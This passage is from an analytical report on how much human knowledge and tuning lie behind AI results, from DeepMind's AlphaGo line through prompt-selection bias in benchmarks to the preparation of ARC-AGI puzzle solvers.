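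The table summarizes the training and results of DeepMind's four systems. In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself. GPUs are graphics chips that also work well for neural networks, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| System | Amount of self-play | Training hardware and time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1.3 million games for one network, 30 million for another | 50 GPUs for about a month | 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion |
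| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million games | 64 GPUs to update the network, 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million games | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that used human games |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,000 TPUs to play, 16 to update the network, 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against the program Stockfish |
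| AlphaZero, shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million games | The same chips, 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games against the program Elmo |
| MuZero, each board game | 1 million updates to the network | 1,000 TPUs to play, 16 to update the network | About equal to AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly stronger in Go |

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet server. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its moves to win more often. Finally, DeepMind trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position.

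During a game, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores mainly the promising continuations. One network suggested moves to explore, and the other rated the resulting positions. AlphaGo also played each line out to the end with a fast, crude move-picker and averaged the results with the second network's ratings. The move-picker had learned from human games too, and used a few handmade features that encoded common-sense knowledge of Go.

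DeepMind gave AlphaGo's networks 48 grids of numbers for each position, which covered more than where the stones were. Some grids showed how many stones a move would capture. Two showed whether a move would start or escape a "ladder", a long chain of forced moves that ends in a capture. Another marked moves that were legal and did not fill in the player's own safe spaces.

DeepMind measured the value of these inputs by removing some of them. When both versions used AlphaGo's search, a network that saw only the stones won 15% of its games against the one with all 48 grids. Adding how long ago each stone was played and how many empty points each group had beside it raised this to 40%. The remaining 28 grids, which included captures and ladders, therefore made a fairly small difference.

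The human games seemed harder to replace. The network improved through self-play won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate people, but the imitation network worked better in AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because people consider a wider variety of good moves. On this evidence alone, a researcher might have concluded that a top Go program needs human games.

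### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

A year later DeepMind removed the human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program that began with random moves and learned entirely from self-play. DeepMind also dropped the fast move-picker and the hand-made inputs, leaving only the stones and the recent history of the board as input.

AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and estimate the winner. In each position, the program searched ahead, which usually produced better moves than the network alone. It then trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the game's result, so the next search started from better suggestions. Training reduced this quantity, along with a small penalty that discourages large weights in the network:

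(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of z, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. If the search goes entirely to one move, and training raises the network's probability for that move from 10% to 50%, the second term falls from 2.3 to 0.7.

Nothing in the formula refers to Go, but the program still had some human knowledge of the game. Silver and colleagues list what someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game:

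- the exact rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move, and the list of legal moves
- a scoring method for finished games
- a network whose input had the shape of a 19 × 19 board
- the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board, which turned each position into eight training examples

Two comparisons suggest that the human games were unnecessary. DeepMind trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design, learning method and search algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and the fast move-picker. These human additions may have held AlphaGo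 Master back, though it is unclear from the match which of them did.

### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) is the final account of AlphaZero. Chess and shogi pieces move in particular directions, so rotating the board changes the game. DeepMind therefore stopped using symmetry, even in Go. It kept the same settings for all three games, except for the learning-rate schedule and the amount of random exploration, which depended on how many legal moves a game usually offers.

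AlphaZero's Go match against AlphaGo Zero suggests that the program could do without built-in knowledge of the board's symmetry if it trained more. AlphaZero, which lacked this knowledge, won 61% of games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had used it and received the same number of updates. But each AlphaZero update covered twice as many positions, and its Go training took 13 days rather than three.

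People still had to describe each game to the machine. Silver and colleagues report in the preprint that they represented a Go position with 17 grids, a chess position with 119 and a shogi position with 362. The chess grids recorded castling rights and repeated positions. The programmers also sorted chess moves into types, such as knight moves and moves in straight lines, to give 4,672 possible outputs. Sorting the moves mattered little, because a plain list led to almost the same final strength, with slightly slower training.

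The matches against conventional programs are less useful for measuring human knowledge, because AlphaZero ran on different hardware from its opponents. AlphaZero and Stockfish each used 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also used four TPUs. Its advantage did not come from examining more positions, since it examined about 60,000 a second to Stockfish's 60 million and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

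### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned a substitute for them. One part of its network turned the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part took that list and a possible move and produced a new list representing the situation after the move. A third part used each list to suggest further moves and estimate the outcome. DeepMind trained all three parts together so that their predictions matched what happened in real games. The lists did not have to describe the board in a form people could read.

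MuZero had help learning the rules. A conventional program still ran the training games and provided the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game. People also supplied the tree search and the layout of the board, but they no longer supplied a way to work out the consequences of moves examined during the search. The same method, with some settings changed, also set a new record on video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console.

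### Marcus, Sutton and Brooks

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) objected to DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. He treats intelligent behaviour as a product of experience and of built-in algorithms, knowledge, and ways of representing information. A true blank slate would rely almost entirely on experience. AlphaGo Zero had the rules and the structure of the board from the start. Its programmers also wrote the tree search and gave its network convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern wherever it appears on the board. Deciding to use symmetry in Go but not in chess also required some human knowledge of both games.

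DeepMind had listed the rules, the board and the symmetry as human knowledge. Marcus and DeepMind disagree about tree search, which DeepMind described as general-purpose and Marcus counts as built-in structure suited to board games. Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, which had no tree search and no knowledge of any game's rules. He assumes that the Atari system could not have reached the top level in Go and concludes that AlphaGo Zero's extra structure explains part of its success. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and did not report the failure, but he offers no direct evidence.

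In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argues that building in human knowledge helps in the short term but later holds systems back, and that methods that can use more computing win as it gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He regards Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over chess knowledge, even though it contained thousands of hand-made features. It did rely more on search than the programs that tried to reason like a chess player.

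Sutton wants developers to build in only methods for discovering knowledge, mainly search and learning, though he also accepts convolution in computer vision. So he and Marcus would both have approved of AlphaZero's main components, but they differ over what its success proves.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that people still supply intelligence, but now do so by designing the network, choosing the training procedure, assembling and labeling the data, and building special chips. He calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand" and wants researchers to count the total cost of a solution.

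These positions imply different ablation results. If Marcus is right, removing tree search should greatly reduce performance, and new kinds of problems should need new built-in machinery. If Sutton is right, removing knowledge of the game should reduce performance only slightly, or even improve it, given enough computing power. If Brooks is right, performance will still depend heavily on human design after that knowledge is removed.

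### What the ablations show

DeepMind reports playing strength in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. The Elo figures come from separate experiments under different conditions, so they cannot be added together.

| Change | Effect in Elo points |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero chooses moves without searching | −2,130 |
| A newer type of network, called residual, replaces AlphaGo's | More than +600 |
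| One network suggests moves and estimates the winner, instead of two | About +600 |
| AlphaGo Zero replaces AlphaGo Master, which used human games and hand-made inputs | +327 |
| AlphaZero replaces AlphaGo Zero, which used symmetry | About +80 (calculated from the 61% win rate) |

The large loss in rating without search supports Marcus, but this ablation removed search only during play. The network had learned by imitating searches, so it kept much of their benefit and still rated 3,055 without searching, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. A fairer ablation would also remove search from training, which would probably lower the rating further.

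Marcus's prediction about new problems was less accurate. He expected a system for both board games and Atari games to need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. Less than two years later, MuZero handled both with less built-in knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. However, it used tree search on Atari games, so it had more built-in machinery than the 2015 Atari system. Marcus also expected language and social reasoning to need their own built-in structures, which no result on games can settle.

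The last two rows of the table and MuZero's results fit Sutton's view that knowledge of the game becomes unnecessary. But DeepMind had thousands of TPUs. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play with far less computing power, improved significantly faster when its developer gave it Go-specific inputs. This is also consistent with Sutton's view, since he says built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. The same piece of knowledge can therefore be valuable in one ablation and worthless in another, depending on how much training the system receives.

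Brooks is right that much of the human labour moved. People made the two changes in network design, each of which added more playing strength than the difference between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2018) tried to count this kind of labour for the AlphaGo systems in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*. But the labour that moved put much less information about Go into the system than human games or a ladder detector did. Residual networks, for example, came from research on image recognition.

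Tree search should count against a system's generality much less than an opening book. It assumes that a program can explore the consequences of possible actions, which suits some problems better than others, but it contains nothing about good Go moves. Silver and colleagues note that after its introduction in computer Go, tree search brought advances in planning and scheduling.

### A general algorithm is not a general player

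*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first system to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the learning algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. The finished chess player could not play shogi because its network was built for an 8 × 8 board with chess pieces, and shogi has a 9 × 9 board and different pieces.

Marcus adds that the Go player might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size, or to try to lose instead of win. A human player could try either as soon as they heard the new rule. In Chollet's terms, each trained player is a skill program, and any generality belongs to the system that produced it.

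AlphaZero's generality had limits. Chess, shogi and Go all have two players, no chance and no hidden information, and DeepMind knew all three games when it designed the algorithm. AlphaZero also needed far more practice than a person could get. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero's chess training used about 240 times that many. The results show that one method can produce experts in several known games, but they provide little evidence of how quickly it would learn an unfamiliar one.

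### AlphaProof and the translated problems

In July 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a valid proof could serve the same purpose in training as a win in a game. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

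People translated the problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof attempted them, whereas human contestants read them in ordinary language. AlphaProof had to find the answers and proofs itself, but the translators decided what each phrase meant and how to define the objects involved, and a convenient definition can make a proof easier. The score was therefore evidence that AlphaProof could prove formal statements, but not that it could translate a problem into one. AlphaProof also took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

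DeepMind already had a language model that translated problems into Lean, and used it to produce millions of training problems. Translation mistakes mattered less in training, where a badly translated problem can still be good practice, than in the competition, where a mistake could have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong statement.

A year later, a version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six new Olympiad problems within the contest's time limit. It worked from the official wording and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything. But as Brooks would have expected, another kind of human help replaced the translation. DeepMind had given the model a selected collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions.

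Automatic translation into Lean has also improved greatly, so a system that works in Lean no longer needs people to translate problems of this kind. An evaluator can now reasonably require such a system to start from the original text. Someone should still check the translated statement, since Lean confirms only that the proof is valid for the statement it was given.

### Competition rules that keep human knowledge out

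An ablation removes human knowledge after developers have put it in. Some competition organisers have tried to stop it from getting in at all.

In 2005 researchers at Stanford University started a competition in general game playing. Each program received the rules of a game, written in a formal language, shortly before the match and then had to play without human help. Programmers therefore could not write an opening book or an evaluation function for a particular game. Organisers could also replace meaningful words in the rules with nonsense, so that a program could not recognise a word such as "king".

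The rules kept out knowledge of individual games, but entrants knew to expect games without chance or hidden information, because the original rule language covered no others. They could therefore prepare general strategies for such games, and CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won three times with Monte Carlo tree search. The programs did not match specialised ones, and in 2018 Silver and colleagues still called general game-playing systems "comparatively weak". However, a program with a few minutes to study a game is at a disadvantage against one that has trained for hours on thousands of chips.

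DeepMind's 2015 Atari experiment imposed a different restriction by requiring the same network design, learning method and settings for all 49 games. The system received the screen image, the score and the available controls, and learned each game from scratch. It reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 games, but scored almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points.

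The researchers used the same settings for every game, so they couldn't tailor the system to each one, but they could still tailor it to Atari games as a group. They chose the settings by experimenting on a handful of the games. They also shrank the screen image, repeated each action for several frames and limited the size of rewards, all of which suited the collection. The games were public, so later researchers knew which ones remained difficult. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the human benchmark on every game in an expanded set of 57, using methods aimed partly at the games on which earlier systems had failed.

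The MineRL competition, which began in 2019, had the strictest rules. Entrants had to train a program to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires collecting wood, making tools and mining iron first. The organisers supplied recordings of human play and limited practice and computing power. They also retrained the leading entries from scratch, so that nobody could submit a program that had practised more than the rules allowed.

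Entrants could still use their knowledge of Minecraft, for example by writing a rule that made the program chop wood first. In 2020 the organisers therefore disguised the actions, and the information about what the player was carrying, as lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, but left the screen image visible. Many teams responded by sorting the disguised actions in the human recordings into groups and having their programs choose among the groups, which required no knowledge of what any action did.

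The disguise made hand-written rules much harder to use, and the task became harder too. The best score fell from about 62 in 2019 to about 40 in 2020, although different teams took part, and nobody found a diamond in either year. In 2021 the organisers added an easier track that allowed hand-written rules, and entrants in that track obtained a diamond, so the restrictions had been keeping out knowledge that mattered.

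DreamerV3, a learning system from 2023, found diamonds in Minecraft without training on human recordings, using the same settings as on a wide range of other tasks. But its developers made the game's blocks break much faster, because a program that is still exploring rarely holds down a button long enough to break one.

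## How much do unreported trials of prompts and settings raise a score?

Rules about what a system may contain do not limit how many versions its developers try before choosing one. A developer might test twenty prompts and report only the best score. The final system would then contain one ordinary prompt and no record of the other nineteen. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes this problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors submitted 77 records, but the list leaves out ideas that people or AI agents tried without success.

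A prompt can score highest because it works better or because it happened to suit the test questions, but only a real improvement carries over to new questions.

### The best of twenty equal prompts

Suppose twenty prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would get 70% of an endless supply of similar questions right. On a test of 200 questions, chance moves each score up or down, with a standard error of

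√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. The highest of twenty independent results from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best prompt will therefore score about 70 + 1.87 × 3.2 = 76%, although it is no better than the other nineteen.

| Equal prompts tried | Average best score, 200 questions | Average best score, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
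| 5 | 73.8% | 71.2% |
| 20 | 76.1% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 72.6% |

These figures assume that the prompts' errors are independent, but people usually test every prompt on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't put any one prompt ahead. A prompt can get ahead by luck only on questions where the prompts get different results. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the gain falls from six points to three.

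Scoring the chosen prompt on a held-out set, meaning questthat nobody used to choose it, removes the bias. If the tester picks the highest-scoring prompt on the first 200 questions and then scores it once on 200 new ones, its expected score is 70% again. The new score is just as noisy, but it no longer tends to be too high. This works only if the held-out score plays no part in the choice. The bias returns if a developer dislikes the result, tries another prompt and reports the better held-out score.

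Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same bias on public leaderboards, where the highest of many noisy scores takes first place. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. By repeatedly sampling the tasks and re-ranking the entries, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leading score. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated gain from luck ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

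The standard error of a 79.2% score on 500 tasks is about 1.8 points, so luck added only half a standard error on SWE-bench Verified. Picking the best of twenty equally good prompts with independent errors would have added almost four times as much. Luck probably added less here because most entries were too weak to win by luck and the strong ones succeeded on many of the same tasks. The estimate covers only the entries on the leaderboard, not the versions that developers tried in private. Choosing prompts automatically also inflates scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) finds about as much inflation as chance predicts when a model rewrites a prompt several times and keeps the best version.

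### Few-shot learning with uncounted examples

Selection can also bring in real information about a task. In few-shot learning, a model has to pick up a new task from a handful of examples, often placed in its prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers often used many more labelled examples (questions with known answers) to choose the prompt. For instance, the developers of OpenAI's image classifier CLIP tuned its prompts and label names on the 1.28 million training images in the ImageNet collection, even though CLIP was supposed to recognise ImageNet images without any training examples from it. They reported that tuning the prompts alone raised accuracy by 5%.

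Perez and colleagues tested how well researchers could choose prompts without the extra examples. They gave nine language models factual questions, such as where Dante was born, with about twelve candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. They chose a prompt using only five labelled examples. One method was to hide each example in turn and check how well the model predicted its answer from the other four.

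The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones on average, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. About 27% of the time, the chosen prompt was roughly 13% less accurate than an average one. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help. Some of the gap may be luck, because Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its score on the test questions. Still, choosing one of twelve prompts conveys at most 3.6 bits of information about the task, so those few bits may have raised the score by several points.

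The extra examples also affected which method looked best. ADAPET, a few-shot system that fine-tunes a language model, had a published average of 77.3% on eight language tasks, ahead of two older systems, iPET (76.8%) and PET (74.1%). When Perez and colleagues chose two of ADAPET's training settings using only the 32 examples allowed for each task, its average fell to about 73%, below both older systems. The older systems may also have benefited from extra examples, since Perez and colleagues doubted that anyone had designed such sophisticated methods without looking at some.

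### How sensitive are newer models to wording?

Trying many prompts raises a score less if the model does about equally well with all of them. Older models could be very sensitive to formatting. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which small formatting changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

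*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It varied the prompts without changing the correct answers, and measured the difference between the best and worst scores.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 (points) | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level errors, such as typos and split words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
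| Extra characters at the start and end | 3.32 | 1.60 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 | 5.66 |
| Average | 2.95 | 5.33 |

Nearly all of this range lay below the score for the original wording (2.58 of the 2.95 points for Claude and 5.13 of the 5.33 for GPT-5). A developer who searched through these variants would have gained very little over the original prompt. But nobody designed the variants to raise scores, and the largest effects came from errors that no developer would add on purpose. The changes matter more when comparing models. Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

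Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a much larger range in *The Wording Effect*. They reworded each problem about twenty times and tested eight open models. On a set of school maths problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 38.2% at worst and 99.2% at best. However, the worst score counts a problem as correct only if the model solves every version, while the best score requires only one success. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each version would solve all 21 versions of a problem only 34% of the time (0.95²¹). No single prompt style produced either extreme, so a developer who chose one prompt for the whole test could not expect 99.2%.

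Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on scores on the American law school admission test. Ku compared a bare question, a detailed expert persona with a step-by-step method, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. A better prompt could not have raised scores this high by much.

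Ku's results for a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, show how a short test can lead someone to report a gain that disappears on a longer one. On 77 questions, the model scored 53.2% with the bare question and 70.1% with the letter-only instruction, a gain of about 17 points. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the grading. A grader that accepts only "B" may reject "The answer is B", so a prompt can raise the score by changing how the model presents its answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to rigid answer matching and similar scoring methods. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found, from 140,000 outputs, that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software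 could read the answer. Better grading would remove the gains that come from answer format, but picking the best-scoring of several prompts could still raise the score by luck.

### Trials of training settings

Developers also choose settings for training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. They may train a model dozens of times and publish only the best run. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best result a researcher should expect from any given number of trials. For n settings drawn at random, they estimate it as

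Expected best = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where v is each score that occurred and P is the share of trials at or below it, or strictly below it. The bracket is the probability that v is the highest of n scores. If five trials scored 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68, the expected best of one trial is 64, the average, and the expected best of two is 65.6. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimate tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, whereas averaging over the ten pairs of different trials gives 66.

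The number of trials can determine which method scores higher. Dodge and colleagues compared a simple statistical classifier with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. The classifier did better until about ten trials, after which the network overtook it. They also estimated that matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering system, would take 55 random trials and 18 days on a GPU. The original developers had not reported how they tuned the system or how much computation the tuning took. Of 50 randomly chosen language-processing papers from 2018, only 10% gave the number of trials.

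AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, makes tuning part of the test. It measures how quickly an algorithm can train networks to a set standard on nine jobs, including translation, speech recognition and reconstructing medical scans. In the external-tuning track, entrants supply a range of settings, and only the best of several trials on each job counts. In the self-tuning track, an entry must use one configuration for all nine jobs, apart from the number of examples it processes at once. It may adjust its settings during training, but the time this takes counts against it, so the track allows 1.5 times as long. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that in the first competition, five entries beat the organisers' baseline with external tuning, but only the winner was competitive in the self-tuning track.

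*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest self-tuning results. An entry that was fastest on every job would score 1. The best of the 13 entries, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW, scored 0.568 and reached the required standard on six jobs. On one of the image-recognition jobs, no entry reached the standard.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms. With the best setting for each job, Muon averaged a speed score of 1.97, against 1.51 for NAdamW. With one setting for all nine jobs, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW to 0.99. Muon's advantage therefore depended on tuning it for each job.

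Even this track does not exclude human trial and error. Entrants know the nine jobs in advance and can try many configurations before submitting one, and most entries rely on fixed settings that people found by experiment. The second-placed entry was in practice a well-tuned version of AdamW, the standard algorithm. It was submitted as AdEMAMix, a newer algorithm that adds a long-term memory of past updates to AdamW, but its settings introduced that memory so slowly that it had almost no effect before training ended. A version that really used the memory came twelfth.

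### What each remedy gives up

Testers could give every model the same fixed prompt. This takes little work and stops developers from picking the prompt that scores best, but the prompt may suit some models better than others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. Testers who choose the prompt after seeing results could also favour a model, even by accident.

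Averaging over many prompts makes the result depend less on any one wording. But testing 20 prompts on 200 questions requires 4,000 answers, and the average still depends on which questions the testers used. The average also doesn't show the best performance a model can reach, which matters more to a company that will use one carefully chosen prompt for years.

A declared trial budget keeps that information and shows how many trials it took. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of the prompt that looked best from the score that the whole tuning procedure should achieve on new questions if it were run again with the same budget. Testers need held-out questions to estimate the second score, because the best of twenty trials is still partly luck even when all twenty are declared. The result is a curve instead of a single number, and readers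 have to trust the developers' count. An expert's three trials may also draw on hundreds of earlier ones, and Dodge and colleagues concede that researchers often cannot measure how much such experience helped someone choose which settings to try.

Self-tuning leaves out the extra performance that a skilled person could get from a system, so it may underrate a method like Muon. That loss is usually acceptable when measuring generality, because a system that needs a person to adjust it for each new task is less general than one that adjusts itself. But the tasks also have to be new to the developers. Otherwise they can tune the system beforehand, as AlgoPerf's entrants can, and submit the result as a default setting.

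## Is a model that was trained on similar tasks showing general ability?

Developers who know what kind of task a test contains can train the model on similar tasks, as with the 10,000 look-alike puzzles in the invented example. The model's score may then overstate how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind of task. This problem is easy to see with the ARC puzzles, which Chollet created to measure learning ability as he defined it, because prize-winning developers have to publish their methods.

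### The puzzles

An ARC puzzle is a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. The same rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts. The data files store the ten colours as digits. In this invented puzzle, 0 is black, 3 is green, 4 is yellow and 6 is magenta:

```
Example input   Example output   New input    Answer
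0 3 3 0 0       3 3              0 0 0 0 0    6 6 6
0 3 0 0 6       3 0              6 6 6 0 0    0 6 0
0 3 3 0 6       3 3              0 6 0 0 3
0 0 0 0 0                        0 0 0 0 3
4 0 0 0 0                        0 4 4 0 0
```

The rule is to cut out the largest shape. "Cut out the green shape" would fit this example too, so a real puzzle usually has about three examples to rule out such alternatives.

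ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) share this format, but the newer puzzles combine more steps. One might require the solver to cut out the largest shape, count its holes and then recolour it according to a key elsewhere in the grid. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average human solving times of about 30 seconds for the first set and 300 seconds for the second. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public.

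The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can see the public evaluation set. Testers send the semi-private set to AI companies' servers when they test commercial models, so those companies could in principle have kept the puzzles. Final scores in the annual contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, come from the private set, and entries run without internet access.

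### How people prepared the leading systems

Human preparation has taken a different form in each period of the contest.

| System | What people supplied | What the system worked out on hidden puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | A library of grid operations and a search program | Which operations to combine | About 20%, ARC-AGI-1 |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | Practice puzzles, and ways to turn one puzzle into many | A temporary version of the model for each puzzle | 53.5%, ARC-AGI-1 |
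| NVARC, 2025 | Millions of practice examples, many of them synthetic | The same, starting from a better-prepared model | 24.03%, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Frieder's agents, 2026 | A general model, further training and a harness for writing programs | A program for each puzzle, written and tested from scratch | 87.22%, ARC-AGI-2 |

Each of the 2020 winner's operations performed one simple step on a grid. Three would be enough to solve the invented puzzle by splitting the grid into shapes, picking the largest and cropping to it. A library of 100 operations allows 100³, or a million, three-step sequences, and a computer can try them all and keep those that reproduce every example. The system does find the rule, but only if a programmer has already supplied every step, so it would fail on this puzzle without an operation that picks the largest shape.

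Some developers still use this approach. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver that has no neural network and relies on hand-written detectors for basic concepts. It scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Its developers could look at those puzzles, so the score is weaker evidence of general ability than a result on hidden ones.

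In 2024, entrants made a large advance with test-time training, which means training a model further on each test puzzle's examples before it answers. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest (ARC Prize, 2024). The ARChitects, who won first prize, started with a language model fine-tuned to write grids as text.

A puzzle with three examples provides very little training data, so developers generate more from it. They can hide each example in turn and ask the model to predict it from the other two, which gives three practice puzzles. Each has eight orientations, counting rotations and reflections. If the puzzle uses three colours besides black, there are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways to recolour it. Three examples can thus become as many as 3 × 8 × 504 = 12,096 practice puzzles. Developers assume that turning or recolouring a whole puzzle leaves a valid puzzle. This is human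 knowledge, much like the board symmetry that DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero, but it applies to all the puzzles and doesn't include the rule of any one of them.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to this approach in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). ARC was supposed to reward systems that solve new tasks with few resources, but the 2024 entries multiplied their data and generated many candidate answers. Mitchell suggested calling the results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after Sutton's essay.

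NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won in 2025, kept the ARChitects' design and greatly expanded the preparation. The team broke puzzles down into concepts, used language models to generate new puzzles in stages, and trained its model on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies. NVIDIA says the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns" and did not have to search for a full program. The company was praising the design's efficiency, but this also means that people and other models did much of the work of discovering rules before the contest, when they built the practice set.

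The CompressARC system gives some idea of how far a solver can get without practice puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that it starts with an untrained network for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% on ARC-AGI-2, where NVARC scored 24%. NVARC's network was about 50,000 times larger, so the difference in scores doesn't isolate the effect of the practice puzzles. CompressARC also contains human knowledge, because its developers designed the network around the symmetries of grid puzzles.

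### ARC Prize 2026

The foundation offered a bonus prize for scoring 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and four teams passed that mark in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and Tufa Labs came second. Tufa Labs won the separate contest on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's interactive games, with 72.56%, and Chen came second.

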